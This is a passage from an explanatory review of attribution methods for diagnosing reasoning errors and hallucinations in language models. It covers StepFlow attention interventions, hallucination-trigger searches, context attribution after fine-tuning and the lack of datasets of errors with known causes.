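$$I_{tk} = \left| a_{tk} \, \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial a_{tk}} \right|$$

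The loss $L_t$ is the negative log-probability of token $t$. The scores are averaged over the heads in a layer, rescaled so that each token's scores add up to 1, and averaged again within each pair of steps.

Incorrect solutions differed from correct ones in two ways. In the early layers, most of the score stayed within the current step and its neighbours, and little went to the question. Xu and colleagues call this Shallow Lock-in. In the late layers, the final summary depended mainly on itself and the last few steps, which they call Deep Decay. Correct solutions also lost some of their connection to earlier steps in the late layers, but more slowly.

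To test whether these patterns matter, the researchers used a method called StepFlow to change the models' computation during generation. In the early layers, StepFlow raises attention to the question or to earlier reasoning whenever it falls below a minimum. In the late layers, it adds a small average of the previous step's value vectors at the start of each new step. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 62.0% to 64.5% with only the early-layer change, 64.0% with only the late-layer change and 69.2% with both. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters improved from 54.9% to 66.7%.

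The kinds of errors that StepFlow fixed support the diagnosis. In the AIME problems it corrected, 38% of the original errors came from forgetting a premise and 34% from failing to carry a calculated result forward. Only 10% to 14% were conceptual. Letting the model write longer, with about as much extra computation as StepFlow, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average over two years of AIME from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%.

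However, the experiment does not show that the patterns in the maps caused the original errors. Xu and colleagues describe the causal link as "suggestive rather than formally proved". More attention to earlier text might help even if a lack of it did not cause the error. Length could also explain part of the difference between the maps. Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect solutions were much longer than correct ones, and in a longer solution each token divides the same total among more earlier tokens.

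For the bridge answer, the maps would be more useful for S3 than for S2. They could show that S3 had lost its connection to P2, which says that the bridge opened in the year of the tram. But the maps use absolute values, so they can't show whether P2 supported "three" or opposed it. P2 would do both, because it supplies the tram year used in the subtraction and the opening year that makes the subtraction wrong.

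### Errors from stored knowledge

So far, the wrong year has come from the prompt. Suppose instead that P1 says only "Ines Marlow designed the Alder Bridge." and the model writes "1931" because it memorised a false date in training. Input attribution still has to divide the credit among the input tokens. Most of the credit might go to "Alder Bridge", because replacing the name with an invented one makes "1931" unlikely. That would correctly identify what triggered the date, but an engineer who concluded that the prompt contained the error would find nothing there to correct.

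In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave it only the web link. The model described a different, much better-known paper on an optimisation method called Adam. Fragments of the link were enough to trigger the same mistake, even when random words replaced the rest of the request.

Sun and colleagues searched for triggers by rewriting each prompt many times and finding the group of tokens that most raised the chance of the same hallucination. They then kept half of each prompt's tokens, filled in the rest in four different ways, and counted how often the hallucination returned. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it returned in 46.5% of cases when the tokens were chosen by their method, compared with 19.8% for attention, 19.2% for gradient-based Shapley values and 15.9% for LIME. The measure favours their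 method, which searches for something very similar to what the test measures, while the others are meant to explain one answer to one prompt. Still, high-scoring tokens from a standard attribution often did not reproduce the error in a new context.

Even a trigger that reliably reproduces a hallucination doesn't identify its source in the training data. Sun and colleagues could search OLMo-7B's training data because it is public. Hallucinations that returned more often for a given trigger also tended to appear more often in training documents containing that trigger, with a correlation of 0.72. Outsiders can't run this search for most commercial models.

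The error is harder to explain when the prompt and the weights both contain the wrong date. Blanking out P1 might then lower the log-probability of "1931" only from −0.5 to −0.6, because the model can still recall the year. P1 gets a score of 0.1, about what an irrelevant sentence would get. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that such a score is ambiguous. P1 had little effect on the answer but may still support it. A system that discards passages with low scores could therefore remove one that a reader needs to verify the answer.

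Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They prepared 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three drawn from the fine-tuning texts and three based on texts the models had not seen. They scored the passages before and after fine-tuning with four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. The overlap between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The three methods that use the probability of the response generally gave lower scores after fine-tuning. The scores from TokenShapley, which works with internal vectors, changed little.

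The scores were also barely better than guessing at identifying which passages the model had already learned, with a best result of 52% correct against 50% for chance. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the labels record where a passage came from, not what the model relied on. A fine-tuned model may still read an answer from a passage it has already learned. But the result does mean that an engineer can't tell from a low attribution score whether a passage is irrelevant or merely redundant.

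A simple check is to ask the model when the Alder Bridge opened, without giving it P1 or P2. If it answers 1931, the weights contain the false date or at least a tendency to guess it. That still doesn't prove that the weights caused the error when P1 was present. Changing P1's year to 1928 helps test this, because a model that copies from the prompt will tend to switch to 1928, while one that relies on its weights will tend to stay with 1931.

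### The lack of errors with known causes

To measure how often attribution finds the right cause, researchers need answers that go wrong partway through for known reasons. Several datasets partly meet this need. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) explains that BIG-Bench Mistake marks only the first logical error in each piece of reasoning. The dataset therefore shows where the errors begin but not why, and it leaves out later errors that the first one causes. The labels from Zhu and colleagues also give the locations of errors but not their causes.

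*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors to earlier ones in the work of AI agents that search for information and write reports. It infers a link when one false claim logically supports another or when an agent acts on a false claim, so in the bridge answer it would link S3 to S2 even if the model had calculated "three" directly from the prompt. The cybersecurity questions from Trinh and colleagues have passages of known origin, but they don't provide a collection of errors partway through long answers.

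None of these datasets pairs such errors with causes that researchers have confirmed by changing the suspected source. Researchers should be able to build one for copying errors. They could write many prompts like P1 and P2, collect the answers that use the wrong year, and change that year in the prompt. They would keep the cases in which the error changes with it, then use the rescoring test to label each later mistake as dependent on the first or not. Errors from stored knowledge would be harder to include, because researchers would have to control what the model learned in training.
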